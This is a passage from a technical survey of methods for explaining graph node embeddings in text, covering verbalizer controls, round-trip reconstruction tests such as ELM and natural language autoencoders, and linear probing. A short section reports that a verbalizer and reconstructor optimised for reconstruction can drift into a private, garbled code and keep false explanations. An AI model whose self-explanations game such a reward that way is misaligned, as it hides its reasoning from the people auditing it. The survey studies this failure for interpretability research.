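Graph researchers have run baselines of this kind, but for other tasks. In classification, Petkar and colleagues found that constant vectors scored as well as real graph tokens on ogbn-arxiv when the prompt included the text. In question answering, Di Francesco and colleagues removed the written version of the graph from G-Retriever's prompt, and accuracy fell by 19 to 51 points. Replacing the remaining graph token with the average token then changed the score by about one point at most, so nearly all the graph information the model used had come from the written version.

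#### The same text in two neighbourhoods

We could also copy A's abstract to a new node, B, and link B to two theory papers. GraphSAGE's vector for B would be (1, 0, 1, 0), compared with (1, 0, 0, 1) for A, so the vectors would differ only in the neighbourhood part. If the two descriptions are the same, the verbalizer is leaving out the neighbourhood. If only B's description mentions theory papers nearby, their shared abstract can't explain the difference. The comparison would also work with the averaging GNN, which gives B (1, 0) and A (0.5, 0.5). A faithful description of A's vector would then have to be less certain about theory than a faithful description of B's.

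The nearest existing test is the attack on edges in GTEval, where Zhang, Yu and colleagues changed the neighbourhoods but not the texts. They measured only whether the predicted category was still correct, so for descriptions this control remains a proposal.

The averaging GNN also allows the opposite comparison, because A and C have different texts but the same vector. This comparison can test systems that put both the text and the vector in the prompt, such as the one in *From Nodes to Narratives*. If such a system calls A a theory paper and C a mixed paper, the difference must come from their texts. The descriptions could still be true, but they wouldn't explain the embedding on this point.

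Results from *Mol-LLM* (2025) suggest that a verbalizer's description could draw little on the vector. *Mol-LLM* reports that after ordinary fine-tuning, a language model given both a molecule's graph and its formula as a string of symbols barely used the graph. Replacing some of the symbols at random during training made the model use the graph more.

#### Swapping vectors

Another control gives the verbalizer the prompt for A with the vector of a different paper. The description comes from the text in the prompt if it still fits A, and from the vector if it fits the other paper. For a system like LLaGA, whose prompt contains no text about the node, swapping the vectors of two random papers would be too easy a test, because the vector is the only information about the node. Swapping only the last two numbers of a GraphSAGE vector, or choosing two papers from the same subject area, would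 show whether the description depends on finer details.

A swap can mislead if the vector contains several kinds of information. Di Francesco and colleagues found an example in a variant of their repaired system trained without the features of the graph's entities. On questions about images, giving the model a token from another example lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. When they recomputed the token from another graph but kept the original question, accuracy did not fall. The token had carried information about the question, so the drop was not evidence that the model used the graph. Similarly, a swapped node embedding might change a description only because it signals a different domain.

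One could also keep the node and replace its vector with one from a GNN with random weights, training a separate verbalizer for each GNN. Both vectors depend on the same texts and links, so any systematic difference between the descriptions would reflect what the GNN had learned. If the descriptions were the same, they would be reporting the input. None of the three founding systems included this test, which would be the most direct check for privileged information in a GNN.

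#### Invented entities

A graph version of PersonaQA would use invented products or people, with links that follow rules chosen by the experimenter. The verbalizer could not have learned about them beforehand, so a correct and specific description would have to come from the vector. The words should still be familiar, as in the shuffled version of PersonaQA rather than the fantasy version, because a verbalizer that fails to write "zephyrball" may only lack the word. For example, customers in an invented shop might regularly buy tents with violins, and a description that pairs tents with sleeping bags instead would come from the verbalizer's knowledge of ordinary shops.

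Nobody seems to have done this for node descriptions. Real graphs already contain something similar, though, because A is a theory paper with less theory around it than one would expect. About a third of the links in ogbn-arxiv join papers with different labels. Scoring descriptions separately for papers whose neighbours mostly have another label would take very little extra work.

Another way to rule out prior knowledge is to ask about structure alone. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, asked language models how many steps apart two nodes are, with answers from one to five. Knowing about papers or films doesn't help answer this question. LLaGA gave the exact answer in at most 6.8% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing, mainly because it rarely output a single number. When Guo and colleagues extracted a number from its longer answers, its accuracy was still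 no better than guessing.

Their own system scored much higher, between 36.5% and 76.6%, and they tested it with readable graph tokens, shuffled ones and none. Shuffling clearly lowered the score on some data sets and made little difference on others. On one data set, the system did almost as well with no graph tokens, so its correct answers there must have come mostly from something else, even though the question was purely about the graph.

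## Can a description be checked by turning it back into a vector?

A round-trip test turns a description back into a vector and measures how close the result is to the original. It needs no human-written reference text, and it works for vectors that belong to no existing node. But it tests only whether the description carries enough information to rebuild the vector, so a false or even unreadable description can pass.

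### Two ways to score the result

Let $z$ be the original vector and $\hat z$ the vector rebuilt from the description. One common score is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(z, \hat z) = \frac{z \cdot \hat z}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert \hat z \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The other is the share of variance recovered,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - \bar z \rVert^2},$$

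where $\bar z$ is the average of all the vectors and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over nodes. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. A program that ignores the description and always returns $\bar z$ scores 0.

Cosine similarity has no such fixed zero point. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and two random ones have an average cosine similarity of 0.8. A program that always returns $\bar z$ then gets an average cosine similarity of $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$, although it recovers none of the variance. This problem also arises in practice. In GraphInfer-Bench, similarities computed with one text encoder were high even for GraphGPT's mostly wrong answers.

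### ELM's consistency scores

ELM, the system that describes films and their viewers, came with two tests of this kind. For films, Tennenholtz and colleagues define semantic consistency as

$$SC(o, w) = d\big(P(o),\, w\big),$$

where $w$ is the film's vector, $o$ is ELM's text, $P$ turns the text into a vector and $d$ is cosine similarity. $P$ is the same text encoder that made the film vectors in the first place, so nobody had to train a reconstructor.

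Behavioral consistency measures whether the text predicts ratings. For a user profile, a program ranks films by how similar their texts are to the profile, and the score measures how well this ranking matches the user's ratings. For a film, the program ranks users instead.

A hundred human raters also judged 40 outputs for each of the 24 film tasks. The table shows their scores for consistency with the plot, from 0 to 1, on six of the tasks.

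| Task | Semantic consistency | Behavioral consistency | Raters: fits the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch the film to a producer | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Summarize the plot | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Write a sadder version | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Similarities and differences of two random films | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Differences from the nearest film | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Things in common with the nearest film | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

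Semantic consistency is between 0.77 and 0.96 on all 24 tasks. Tennenholtz and colleagues don't report a score for text about the wrong film, so we can't tell how much of this score any text about a film would get. The raters' scores vary far more, and their correlation with semantic consistency across the tasks is only about 0.34. We should expect some disagreement, because a sadder version of a film has to depart from the original plot.

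When ELM compares two random films, semantic consistency is 0.86, but the raters gave 0.37 for consistency with the plots and 0.40 for coherence. One likely reason is that all texts of this type resemble one another. A sample target notes that the first film is a comedy set in South Korea and the second a drama set in the United States. If ELM swapped "first" and "second", these statements would be false, but the text would contain the same words and its vector would probably change little. This task also involves two film vectors, and the paper's appendix describes comparing ELM's output with the embedding of the target text instead. A high score may therefore show only that two lists of similarities resemble each other.

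The task with the lowest semantic consistency has one of the highest ratings from people. Its texts are short and general, for example that both films are British dramas. Such a text can be true but give very little information about either film, so the low score is arguably deserved. Raters judged whether the text fits the films, while semantic consistency also depends on how much the text leaves out.

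For users, the behavioral score has its own weakness. Tennenholtz and colleagues pick films at random and count an unrated film as zero stars. The average user rated only a tiny fraction of the films, so if every film is equally likely to be picked, nearly all the ratings will be zeros. The score would depend mostly on which films a person watched and much less on which ones they liked.

#### Films that don't exist

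A round-trip test is most useful for vectors that have no true description. Tennenholtz and colleagues took the midpoint between the vector of *Forrest Gump* and that of another film, and had ELM write a summary, a review or a pitch for the imaginary film. They gave the same tasks to GPT-4 and a large version of PaLM 2, with the titles and a worked example instead of the vector. ELM's texts came closer to the midpoint, but the comparison favours ELM because only ELM received the midpoint's position. When the researchers varied the proportions of the two films, ELM's scores tended to fall as the vector moved further from both.

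The researchers also used viewers' tags to learn directions that stand for attributes, then moved vectors in those directions. One user's original profile said the user disliked light-hearted and comic films. After the researchers moved that user's vector in the "funny" direction, ELM's profile said the user liked funny films with a lot of humour. This is good evidence that the text depends on the vector, because the researchers knew what they had changed and no real user's profile could have supplied the answer. But the new profile also mentioned suspense and visual style, and the experiment doesn't test those claims.

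### Training a verbalizer on the round trip

ELM was trained on target texts, and its round-trip scores were computed after training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) made the round trip the training objective in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method explains the activations of language models, not node embeddings.

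A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, that start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word vector and writes an explanation of at most about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which stops at the layer the activation came from, receives only the explanation and returns a vector.

In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote down which features a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. After this stage, the pair recovered 30% to 40% of the variance. Like the targets of ELM and GraphTranslator, the guesses were based on the input, not on the vector.

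Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes explanations $t$ of an activation $h$, and each earns the reward

$$r(h, t) = -\lVert h - R(t) \rVert^2,$$

where $R$ is the reconstructor. Training makes explanations with a higher reward more probable. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from the current explanations. The pair ends up recovering 60% to 80% of the variance.

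#### Do the explanations become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations in five settings where they knew something the activation should encode. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model with the full input would do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that the explanations reveal anything that couldn't be inferred from the input.

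Their editing experiments are stronger evidence. Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The explanation of its activation just before the second line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" in roughly half the attempts. In another experiment they changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations about even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely.

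The reward does not require the text to mean what it seems to mean, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs without the initial target texts, the explanations became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. In the final systems, paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only a little, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

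#### False claims that survive training

The explanations also contain many false claims about the input, and training did not noticeably reduce their frequency. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names and details. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried using the reconstructor to find such errors by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge single claims. Claims that were repeated at neighbouring positions in the text were more likely to be true.

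They acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't encode, and that some information in an activation may be impossible to put into words. In one of their audits, the explanations referred to an invented Oxford study that the target model had learned about in training. The autoencoder's training text didn't contain this study, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had the same knowledge in its own weights. This may not matter for an audit of the whole model, since both the activation and the verbalizer's weights can reveal what the model learned, but it does matter for anyone who wants to know what a particular vector contains.

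### Good reconstructions from false explanations

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much an autoencoder depends on the texts it starts from. They trained one for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another whose starting texts Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. They had Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 unseen texts into claims and grade each claim as true or false, with partial credit.

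| Starting texts | Variance recovered, before and after reinforcement learning | True claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is objectively true of the input text, whether or not it convinces people. They avoid "true" because nobody knows what the model was really computing.

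The two autoencoders recovered almost the same share of the variance, though one produced about ten times as many true claims as the other. In the ordinary autoencoder, the reconstruction improved while the explanations became less accurate, so a rising round-trip score doesn't guarantee better text.

Part of the reason may be that the reconstruction relies mostly on a small amount of true content. Even when told to write only false statements, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word strongly affects the activation at that position. An autoencoder that started from only the last paragraph of each guess, which describes the final word, still recovered 67% of the variance. False claims can also be informative. If the verbalizer makes the same mistake whenever a text is about exercise, the reconstructor can learn to associate that mistake with exercise.

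The experiment used one fairly small and old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as the configuration it was based on. Larger autoencoders do better. With the one for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named things and 24% of claims about details were true. But that autoencoder recovered 61% of the variance, less than the one for Qwen2.5-7B, so the reconstruction score doesn't rank these two by accuracy either.

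Training did remove text that never varied. In another run, every starting text ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer dropped it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A round trip can thus remove filler, including the fixed opening words of LLaGA's descriptions, but it does not remove invented details that vary with the vector.

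#### Rewarding true details

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026), using Qwen 3.6-27B, found that about 90% of the specific claims in explanations, such as names, numbers and quotations, had no support in the input. The author then rewrote 400 explanations in two ways. Replacing the specifics with others of the same type, such as Bing Maps for Stripe, lowered the share of variance recovered by 0.219. Changing the topic and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. The reconstruction therefore depended more on the specifics, which were mostly unsupported, than on the general content that readers are advised to trust.

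This seems to conflict with the finding that deleting true claims does more damage than deleting false ones, but the experiments differ. Deleting a name only removes information, while swapping it gives the reconstructor misleading information. Another post, *NLA thought anchors* (2026), finds that the first sentence matters most for reconstruction, whereas the Qwen2.5-7B experiment suggests that the last paragraph does. The most important part may therefore depend on the model and the task.

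The author adds a reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the input. Over 800 more training steps, this share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while the variance recovered stayed at about 0.42. The verbalizer could evidently have used true details all along, but the original reward did not encourage this. The result comes from a single model, and the check counts only exact matches. For a node description, the same reward would favour names copied from the paper's abstract, which would make the text more accurate about the node but not necessarily about the vector.

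### Useful vectors that don't turn into sensible text

A failed round trip is also hard to interpret, because a vector can work well for its task even if a language model decodes it into nonsense. *LLM2VEC-GEN* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026) shows this with text embeddings. Its method appends ten special tokens to a question and trains them to represent the answer the language model would give. One loss brings the resulting embedding close to another encoder's embedding of that answer, and the other requires the language model to write out the answer from the ten tokens.

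Embeddings trained with both losses scored 67.9 on ten standard tasks, such as search and classification, and the language model could turn more than 81% of the embeddings into a valid response to the question. Without the second loss, the task score was almost the same, at 67.5, but the model could turn almost none of the embeddings into a valid response. With only the second loss, the task score fell to 43.1.

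A GNN's embeddings are like the version without the second loss, since nothing in their training connects them to a language model. If decoding such a vector produces nonsense, the information may still be there, and the only problem may be that no one has trained a verbalizer to decode it. A verbalizer trained afterwards could do better.

In *SemCSE-Multi*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) trained such a decoder for embeddings of abstracts in invasion biology, the study of species that spread into new ecosystems. Each abstract has separate embeddings for aspects such as the species or the method. A small network turns an embedding into five input vectors for a frozen language model, which then writes a one-sentence summary of that aspect.

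They scored the decoder by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses from at each step. Lower is better. The table gives Llama 3 8B's perplexity on the correct summaries under four conditions.

| Aspect | Own embedding | Rebuilt from the map | Another paper's embedding | No embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 5.00 | 5.94 | 13.94 | 37.87 |
| Methodology | 5.37 | 6.67 | 16.37 | 94.08 |
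| Recommendation | 13.14 | 17.82 | 27.14 | 65.50 |

The gap between the first and third columns shows that the decoder uses information specific to each paper. The gap between the last two columns shows how much even the wrong embedding helps, because it still indicates what type of sentence to write. A test that compared only the first and last columns would attribute both effects to the embedding. Results are worst for recommendations, probably because few abstracts contain any and the training summaries sometimes included made-up ones.

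The second column tests points on a two-dimensional map of the papers. Brinner and Zarrieß placed a paper on the map, removed it, computed an embedding for the empty spot, and decoded that embedding. The result fitted the removed paper's summary almost as well as the result from the paper's own embedding did. This tests empty regions better than ELM's midpoints do, because there is a real text to compare against. However, it requires paired summaries, which a round trip doesn't.

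### Building the test for node embeddings

For LLaGA's vectors, the test could work as it did for ELM, because the text encoder that produced a node's vector can also encode the description. A GNN can't encode the description directly, because it computes a vector from a graph and the description is text.

One could insert the description in place of the node's own text, keep the real neighbours and run the GNN again. But this gives misleading scores. Take paper A, the theory paper with two neural network neighbours, whose vector is (0.5, 0.5) in the averaging GNN. The description "a theory paper" has the features (1, 0), and together with the real neighbours it reproduces (0.5, 0.5) exactly. The faithful description, "half theory, half neural networks", gives

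$$\tfrac12(0.5, 0.5) + \tfrac12(0, 1) = (0.25,\ 0.75),$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original. The faithful text scores worse because the graph has already supplied the neighbours' share.

The reconstructor should therefore receive only the description. It could be a language model with an extra layer that outputs a vector, trained on the descriptions and embeddings of some nodes and tested on others. Suppose most theory papers cite other theory papers, so the average embedding of papers described as "a theory paper" is (0.9, 0.1). Given that description for A, the reconstructor would return this average, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.78 to A's embedding. Given "half theory, half neural networks", it would return (0.5, 0.5), so the right description would now score higher.

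Such a reconstructor works for only one trained model. It would fail if the GNN were retrained, or even after a harmless rotation of all the vectors.

#### Failures it would catch

The test would catch a generic description, because a text that fits every computer vision paper produces nearly the same vector for all of them. It would also reveal omissions. If a GNN's embeddings reflect how many neighbours a node has, a description that leaves this out should score lower, but comparing the description with the node's abstract can't reveal the omission.

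Deleting claims one by one could expose some details that didn't come from the vector. For example, GraphSAGE's mean aggregation doesn't preserve the number of neighbours, so deleting "two hundred neighbours" from a description should make no difference to the reconstruction.

Small omissions can still go unnoticed. If a property accounts for 2% of the variance, leaving it out lowers the score by about 0.02, even if another program relies heavily on that property. It would help to also give the rebuilt vector to the program that normally uses the embedding, such as a link predictor, and check whether it still predicts the same links. One could also edit the description, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rabbit, and see whether the predicted links change accordingly.

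#### Failures it would miss

The most serious gap in this check is that a false description can get a perfect score. Papers A and C have different texts and neighbours but the same vector. If a verbalizer describes C as "a theory paper surrounded by neural network papers", the reconstructor can return exactly the right vector, (0.5, 0.5), even though the description is false of C and doesn't follow from the vector. Deleting claims from the description doesn't reveal the error, because the reconstructor needs both halves of the sentence to reach (0.5, 0.5).

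Sampling several descriptions of the same vector might reveal what the vector leaves ambiguous. Suppose some describe a theory paper among neural network papers, and others describe a paper that mixes the two topics among papers that also mix them. If all of these descriptions convert back to the same vector, the vector doesn't determine which is right. Sampling would miss this ambiguity if the verbalizer always made the same guess.

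A description could pass this test without explaining what the embedding encodes. A node embedding often has only 128 entries, so a verbalizer could write out the numbers, rounded to two digits. The reconstruction would be nearly perfect, and even paraphrasing the text would leave the numbers unchanged. More subtly, a description could only name a well-known paper, such as ALBERT. A reconstructor built on a language model may contain information about ALBERT's topic and citations, and could use it to produce a good vector from the name. The reader would learn which paper the node represents, but not which information about that paper the GNN has preserved in the embedding.

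The score also doesn't show where the description came from. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* mentions an experiment in which a language model wrote explanations from the input text alone, and these reconstructed the activation about as well as the real verbalizer's explanations did. A graph version would need the same comparison, with descriptions written from the node's abstract alone.

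Pairs of nodes with the same abstract would make that comparison sharper. Paper A and its copy B, which has theory neighbours, have the GraphSAGE vectors (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0). The reconstructor would have to return the same vector for both if it were given a description based on their shared abstract. The best such vector is the midpoint, (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with each of them but recovers none of the variance between the two.

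## What does probing find that a description leaves out?

A round-trip test can show that a description leaves something out, but not what it leaves out. A probe tests for one property chosen in advance, such as the number of links a node has. It is a simple model that learns to predict that property from the embedding, without using a description.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

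$$\hat y_v = w \cdot z_v + b.$$

Here $z_v$ is the embedding of node $v$ and $\hat y_v$ is the prediction. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on some of the nodes, leaving the embeddings unchanged, and test the probe on others.

Suppose again that each paper has two features, its shares of theory and neural network vocabulary, and that a GNN adds the features of all the neighbours to the paper's own. Paper A, the theory paper with two neural network neighbours, gets

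$$(1,0) + (0,1) + (0,1) = (1,2).$$

A theory paper with five theory neighbours and one neural network neighbour has the embedding (6, 1). Each paper's features add up to 1, so the entries of an embedding add up to the number of neighbours plus one. A probe with $w = (1,1)$ and $b = -1$ therefore gives each paper's exact degree, which is 2 for A and 6 for the other paper.

If the GNN averages instead of adding, the entries always add up to 1 and this probe outputs 0 for every paper. Another probe might still beat guessing. For example, if theory papers have four links on average, neural network papers have ten, and most papers link to others on the same topic, a probe with $w = (4,10)$ and $b = 0$ would be roughly right for most papers. For A, whose averaged embedding is (0.5, 0.5), it would predict seven links instead of two. This probe predicts the degree from the topic, much as a verbalizer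 fills in details that usually go with a topic.

Researchers usually score probes for numerical properties with $R^2$, which is computed like the share of variance recovered in a round-trip test, but for the property instead of the vector. If three papers have 2, 4 and 6 links and the probe predicts 3, 4 and 5, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances of the true counts from their average add up to 8, so $R^2 = 1 - 2/8 = 0.75$. For categories such as subject areas, researchers use a linear classifier and report its accuracy.

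### Is the property in the embedding or in the probe?

A powerful probe might compute a property that the GNN never made explicit, which is partly why *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?* (Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez, 2024) uses linear probes. But as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains, linear probes detect only properties that the embedding encodes linearly, and neural networks may well encode some properties in other ways. In *Fast and Featureless Node Representation Learning with Partial Pairwise Supervision* (2026), replacing a linear probe with a small neural network substantially raised the scores of every embedding method tested on Cora.

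Control tasks help to interpret a high probing score. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) ran several on SynFlowNet, a model that designs drug-like molecules. SynFlowNet produces one embedding per molecule rather than per node, but the controls would work for nodes too. In one, they shuffled the correct answers among the molecules, and the probes did no better than chance. This rules out some mistakes in the experiment, but it is a weak control, because no probe could predict randomly shuffled answers for molecules it has not seen.

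Next, they gave the probes a list of simple chemical counts and fragments instead of the embedding. The embedding scored at most 0.036 higher than this list on any property and scored lower on four of the eleven. Finally, they probed embeddings from a network with the same design but random weights. The score for drug-likeness was 0.581, compared with 0.586 for the trained network, and no property gained more than 0.036 from training. Training had clearly changed the model, since the untrained version can't design useful molecules, but these probes did not detect the change.

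Researchers have already used probes on node embeddings to run the control that the previous sections suggested for verbalizers. In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026) trained graph convolutional networks without labels, using eight methods, and then used linear probes to predict each node's category. For comparison, they averaged each node's features with those of its neighbours twice, with no learned weights. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent, with the eight training methods averaged.

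| Graph | Untrained network | Trained network | Fixed averaging | Node's own features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.2 | 80.1 | 82.0 | 60.2 |
| CiteSeer | 59.1 | 66.8 | 72.3 | 62.4 |
| PubMed | 73.9 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 72.9 |
| Coauthor CS | 91.1 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 92.1 |

Training improved the network on all four graphs, but the average result across methods did not beat fixed averaging on any of them. Some individual methods did, including the one that Copetti and colleagues selected for Cora after tuning, which beat fixed averaging by 1.7 points. Still, if a verbalizer correctly names a paper's topic from a trained GNN's vector, most of that information was probably available without training.

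Fixed averaging can also destroy information, as it did for papers A and C. On the Roman-empire graph, where linked nodes seldom share a category, a probe scored 64.5% on the nodes' own features but only 44.8% after averaging. When Copetti and colleagues gave the probe both the nodes' own features and the averaged ones, it scored 76.0%.

The way a probe is trained can distort comparisons between trained and untrained networks. On Coauthor CS, training the network seemed to add 9.6 points when the probe was trained only briefly. The gain fell to 1.2 points after the researchers rescaled the embeddings so that trained and untrained ones had matching lengths, even though rescaling doesn't change which linear classifications are possible.

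#### Presence and use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a property is present in an embedding. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues argue that if a probe can predict a property from an embedding, the property is useful for the GNN's task. The SynFlowNet results count against this, because the probes could predict the same properties from a network with random weights, which has not been trained for any task.

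To test for use, one has to intervene by removing the property from the embedding and checking what changes. With a linear probe, one can remove the direction that the probe relies on:

$$z' = z - \frac{w \cdot z}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Removing the direction of the degree probe's weights (1, 1) from A's summed embedding (1, 2) gives $(1,2) - 1.5\,(1,1) = (-0.5,\ 0.5)$. The entries now add up to 0 for every paper, so the degree probe no longer works, but A's first entry minus its second is still $-1$. If a link predictor gets worse with the new vectors, it was using the removed direction. It may not have been using degree, though, because other properties may lie partly in that direction.

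In a related intervention, A S and colleagues trained a second network to rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few features out of 1,024, set one feature to zero, and converted the result back into an embedding. For the clearest features, this worsened the probes' predictions of the targeted property 8 to 23 times as much as their predictions of the other properties on average. But they checked only the probes' predictions and did not rerun the molecule generator, so this doesn't show that the generator uses these features.

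### Degree, centrality and clustering

Researchers have probed embeddings for several properties that rarely appear in a node's text. One is the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other. Another is betweenness centrality, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through a node. A third is eigenvector centrality, which is high for nodes whose neighbours also have high values.

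In an early study, *Exploring the Semantic Content of Unsupervised Graph Embeddings*, Bonner, Kureshi and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to predict properties of nodes from embeddings made from links alone. They divided each property's values into six classes. With DeepWalk embeddings of a Facebook network, the best classifier scored 34% for degree, compared with about 30% for always choosing the most common class. For eigenvector centrality, it scored 63%, compared with about 31%.

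Degree, the simplest property, was hard to recover, probably because DeepWalk gives similar vectors to nodes that are close together in the graph. Neighbours tend to have similar eigenvector centrality by definition, but a node with three hundred links can easily be next to a node with two.

Other methods are designed to give similar vectors to nodes with similar roles, wherever they are in the graph. *Towards Understanding and Evaluating Structural Node Embeddings* (2021) compared each node with its five nearest neighbours in the vector space. For most of these methods, these neighbours had similar degrees to the node, but their betweenness and clustering matched less well. Methods based on closeness in the graph, such as node2vec, a relative of DeepWalk, did poorly.

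Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Probing for Graph Representation Learning*, extended the comparison to GNNs. Their centrality probe, a small neural network, receives the embeddings of two nodes and predicts which is more central. Their distance probe learns a matrix $B$ such that

$$\lVert B(z_u - z_v) \rVert^2$$

comes close to the number of steps between nodes $u$ and $v$, for pairs at most three steps apart. Its score is the inverse of the total error. The table shows their results for Cora when the methods started from random node features. The control is an ordinary neural network that ignores the links.

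| Embedding method | Eigenvector centrality | Betweenness centrality | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 75.12 | 76.12 | 12.98 |
| Graph convolutional network | 73.60 | 70.24 | 11.24 |
| GraphSAGE | 72.42 | 58.01 | 11.93 |
| Variational graph autoencoder | 72.83 | 71.24 | 24.16 |
| DeepWalk | 58.13 | 54.12 | 11.98 |
| Control | 57.35 | 53.80 | 11.24 |

The GNNs' embeddings carry much more information about eigenvector centrality than the control does. Only the variational graph autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct links, is far ahead of the control on distance. GraphSAGE's score for betweenness is only about four points above the control's.

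The ranking of the methods is safer evidence than their exact scores. On another graph, Flickr, the control scored 23.13 for eigenvector centrality, although guessing between two answers should score about 50. Either the score is not plain accuracy or something went wrong in that experiment.

Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues probed the atoms' vectors in GNNs that predict whether a drug is toxic. In the last layer before these vectors are combined, $R^2$ was 0.85 for degree, 0.49 for betweenness and 0.09 for closeness, which measures how near a node is to all the others. The probe for clustering failed to converge. The score for degree may come partly from the atom's type, which is one of the GNN's inputs and limits how many bonds the atom can form. Clustering would be hard to find in any model of these molecules, because triangles of atoms are rare and so clustering hardly varies.

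Some omissions are unavoidable. *Information Loss and Disparate Effects in Network Embeddings* (2025) cites a proof that if the dot product of two nodes' vectors has to indicate whether the nodes are linked, short vectors cannot capture a graph in which many nodes have both few links and high clustering. Giving each node a second vector removes many such limits.

### Explaining single dimensions

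A probe usually combines all the dimensions of an embedding. In many ordinary embeddings, a single dimension has no meaning of its own. Two other methods, XM and DINE, try to give each dimension a meaning by changing the embeddings.

XM is the method of Shafi and colleagues mentioned in the first section. It uses seven properties of a node, including degree, clustering and the average degree of its neighbours. For each node, XM multiplies every entry of the embedding $z_v$ by every entry of the list of properties $f_v$:

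$$E_v = \frac{z_v f_v^{T}}{\lVert z_v \rVert\, \lVert f_v \rVert}.$$

The resulting table has a row for each dimension and a column for each property. XM adds two terms to the loss of an existing embedding method. One pushes most values in the table towards zero, and the other pushes the rows to differ from one another, so that different properties explain different dimensions.

Shafi and colleagues measure how clear the table is by its nuclear norm, which is lower when the table is simpler or its values are smaller. For 128-dimensional embeddings of an email network, made with SDNE, XM lowered the norm from about 8 to 1.6. They take this to mean that two simple patterns, instead of eight, can approximate the table. But by the formula, every table is already a single pattern, one column multiplied by one row, and rescaling its values to between 0 and 1 adds at most one more. The drop therefore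 seems to reflect smaller values rather than fewer patterns.

The formula also has a more basic weakness. Suppose a node has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a degree of 0.8 and a clustering coefficient of 0.2, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the division, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.18 \\ 0.08 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Degree has four times the value of clustering in both rows simply because this node has a high degree. A probe tests whether either dimension rises and falls with degree from node to node, which the table doesn't show.

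Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues (2023), in *DINE*, connect each dimension to a part of the graph instead of a list of properties. When the dot product of two embeddings predicts a link, each dimension contributes one product to the sum. DINE assigns the link to dimension $d$ if

$$u_d v_d > \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{q \neq d} u_q v_q,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two embeddings and $D$ is the number of dimensions. In other words, the dimension has to contribute more than the others do on average. For example, the embeddings (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) give the products 0.72, 0.03 and 0.02, so the link belongs to the first dimension only. All the links assigned to a dimension form its explanation.

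DINE then makes these explanations clearer with an autoencoder, a network that converts each embedding into a new vector and reconstructs the embedding from it. Its loss penalizes reconstruction errors, overlap between the parts of the graph that different dimensions explain, and dimensions that explain almost nothing. To score the result, Piaggesi and colleagues match each dimension with the community it fits best. Communities are groups of nodes with many links among themselves, which a standard algorithm finds from the links. A perfect match scores 1. The table compares DeepWalk embeddings before and after DINE. A link prediction score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

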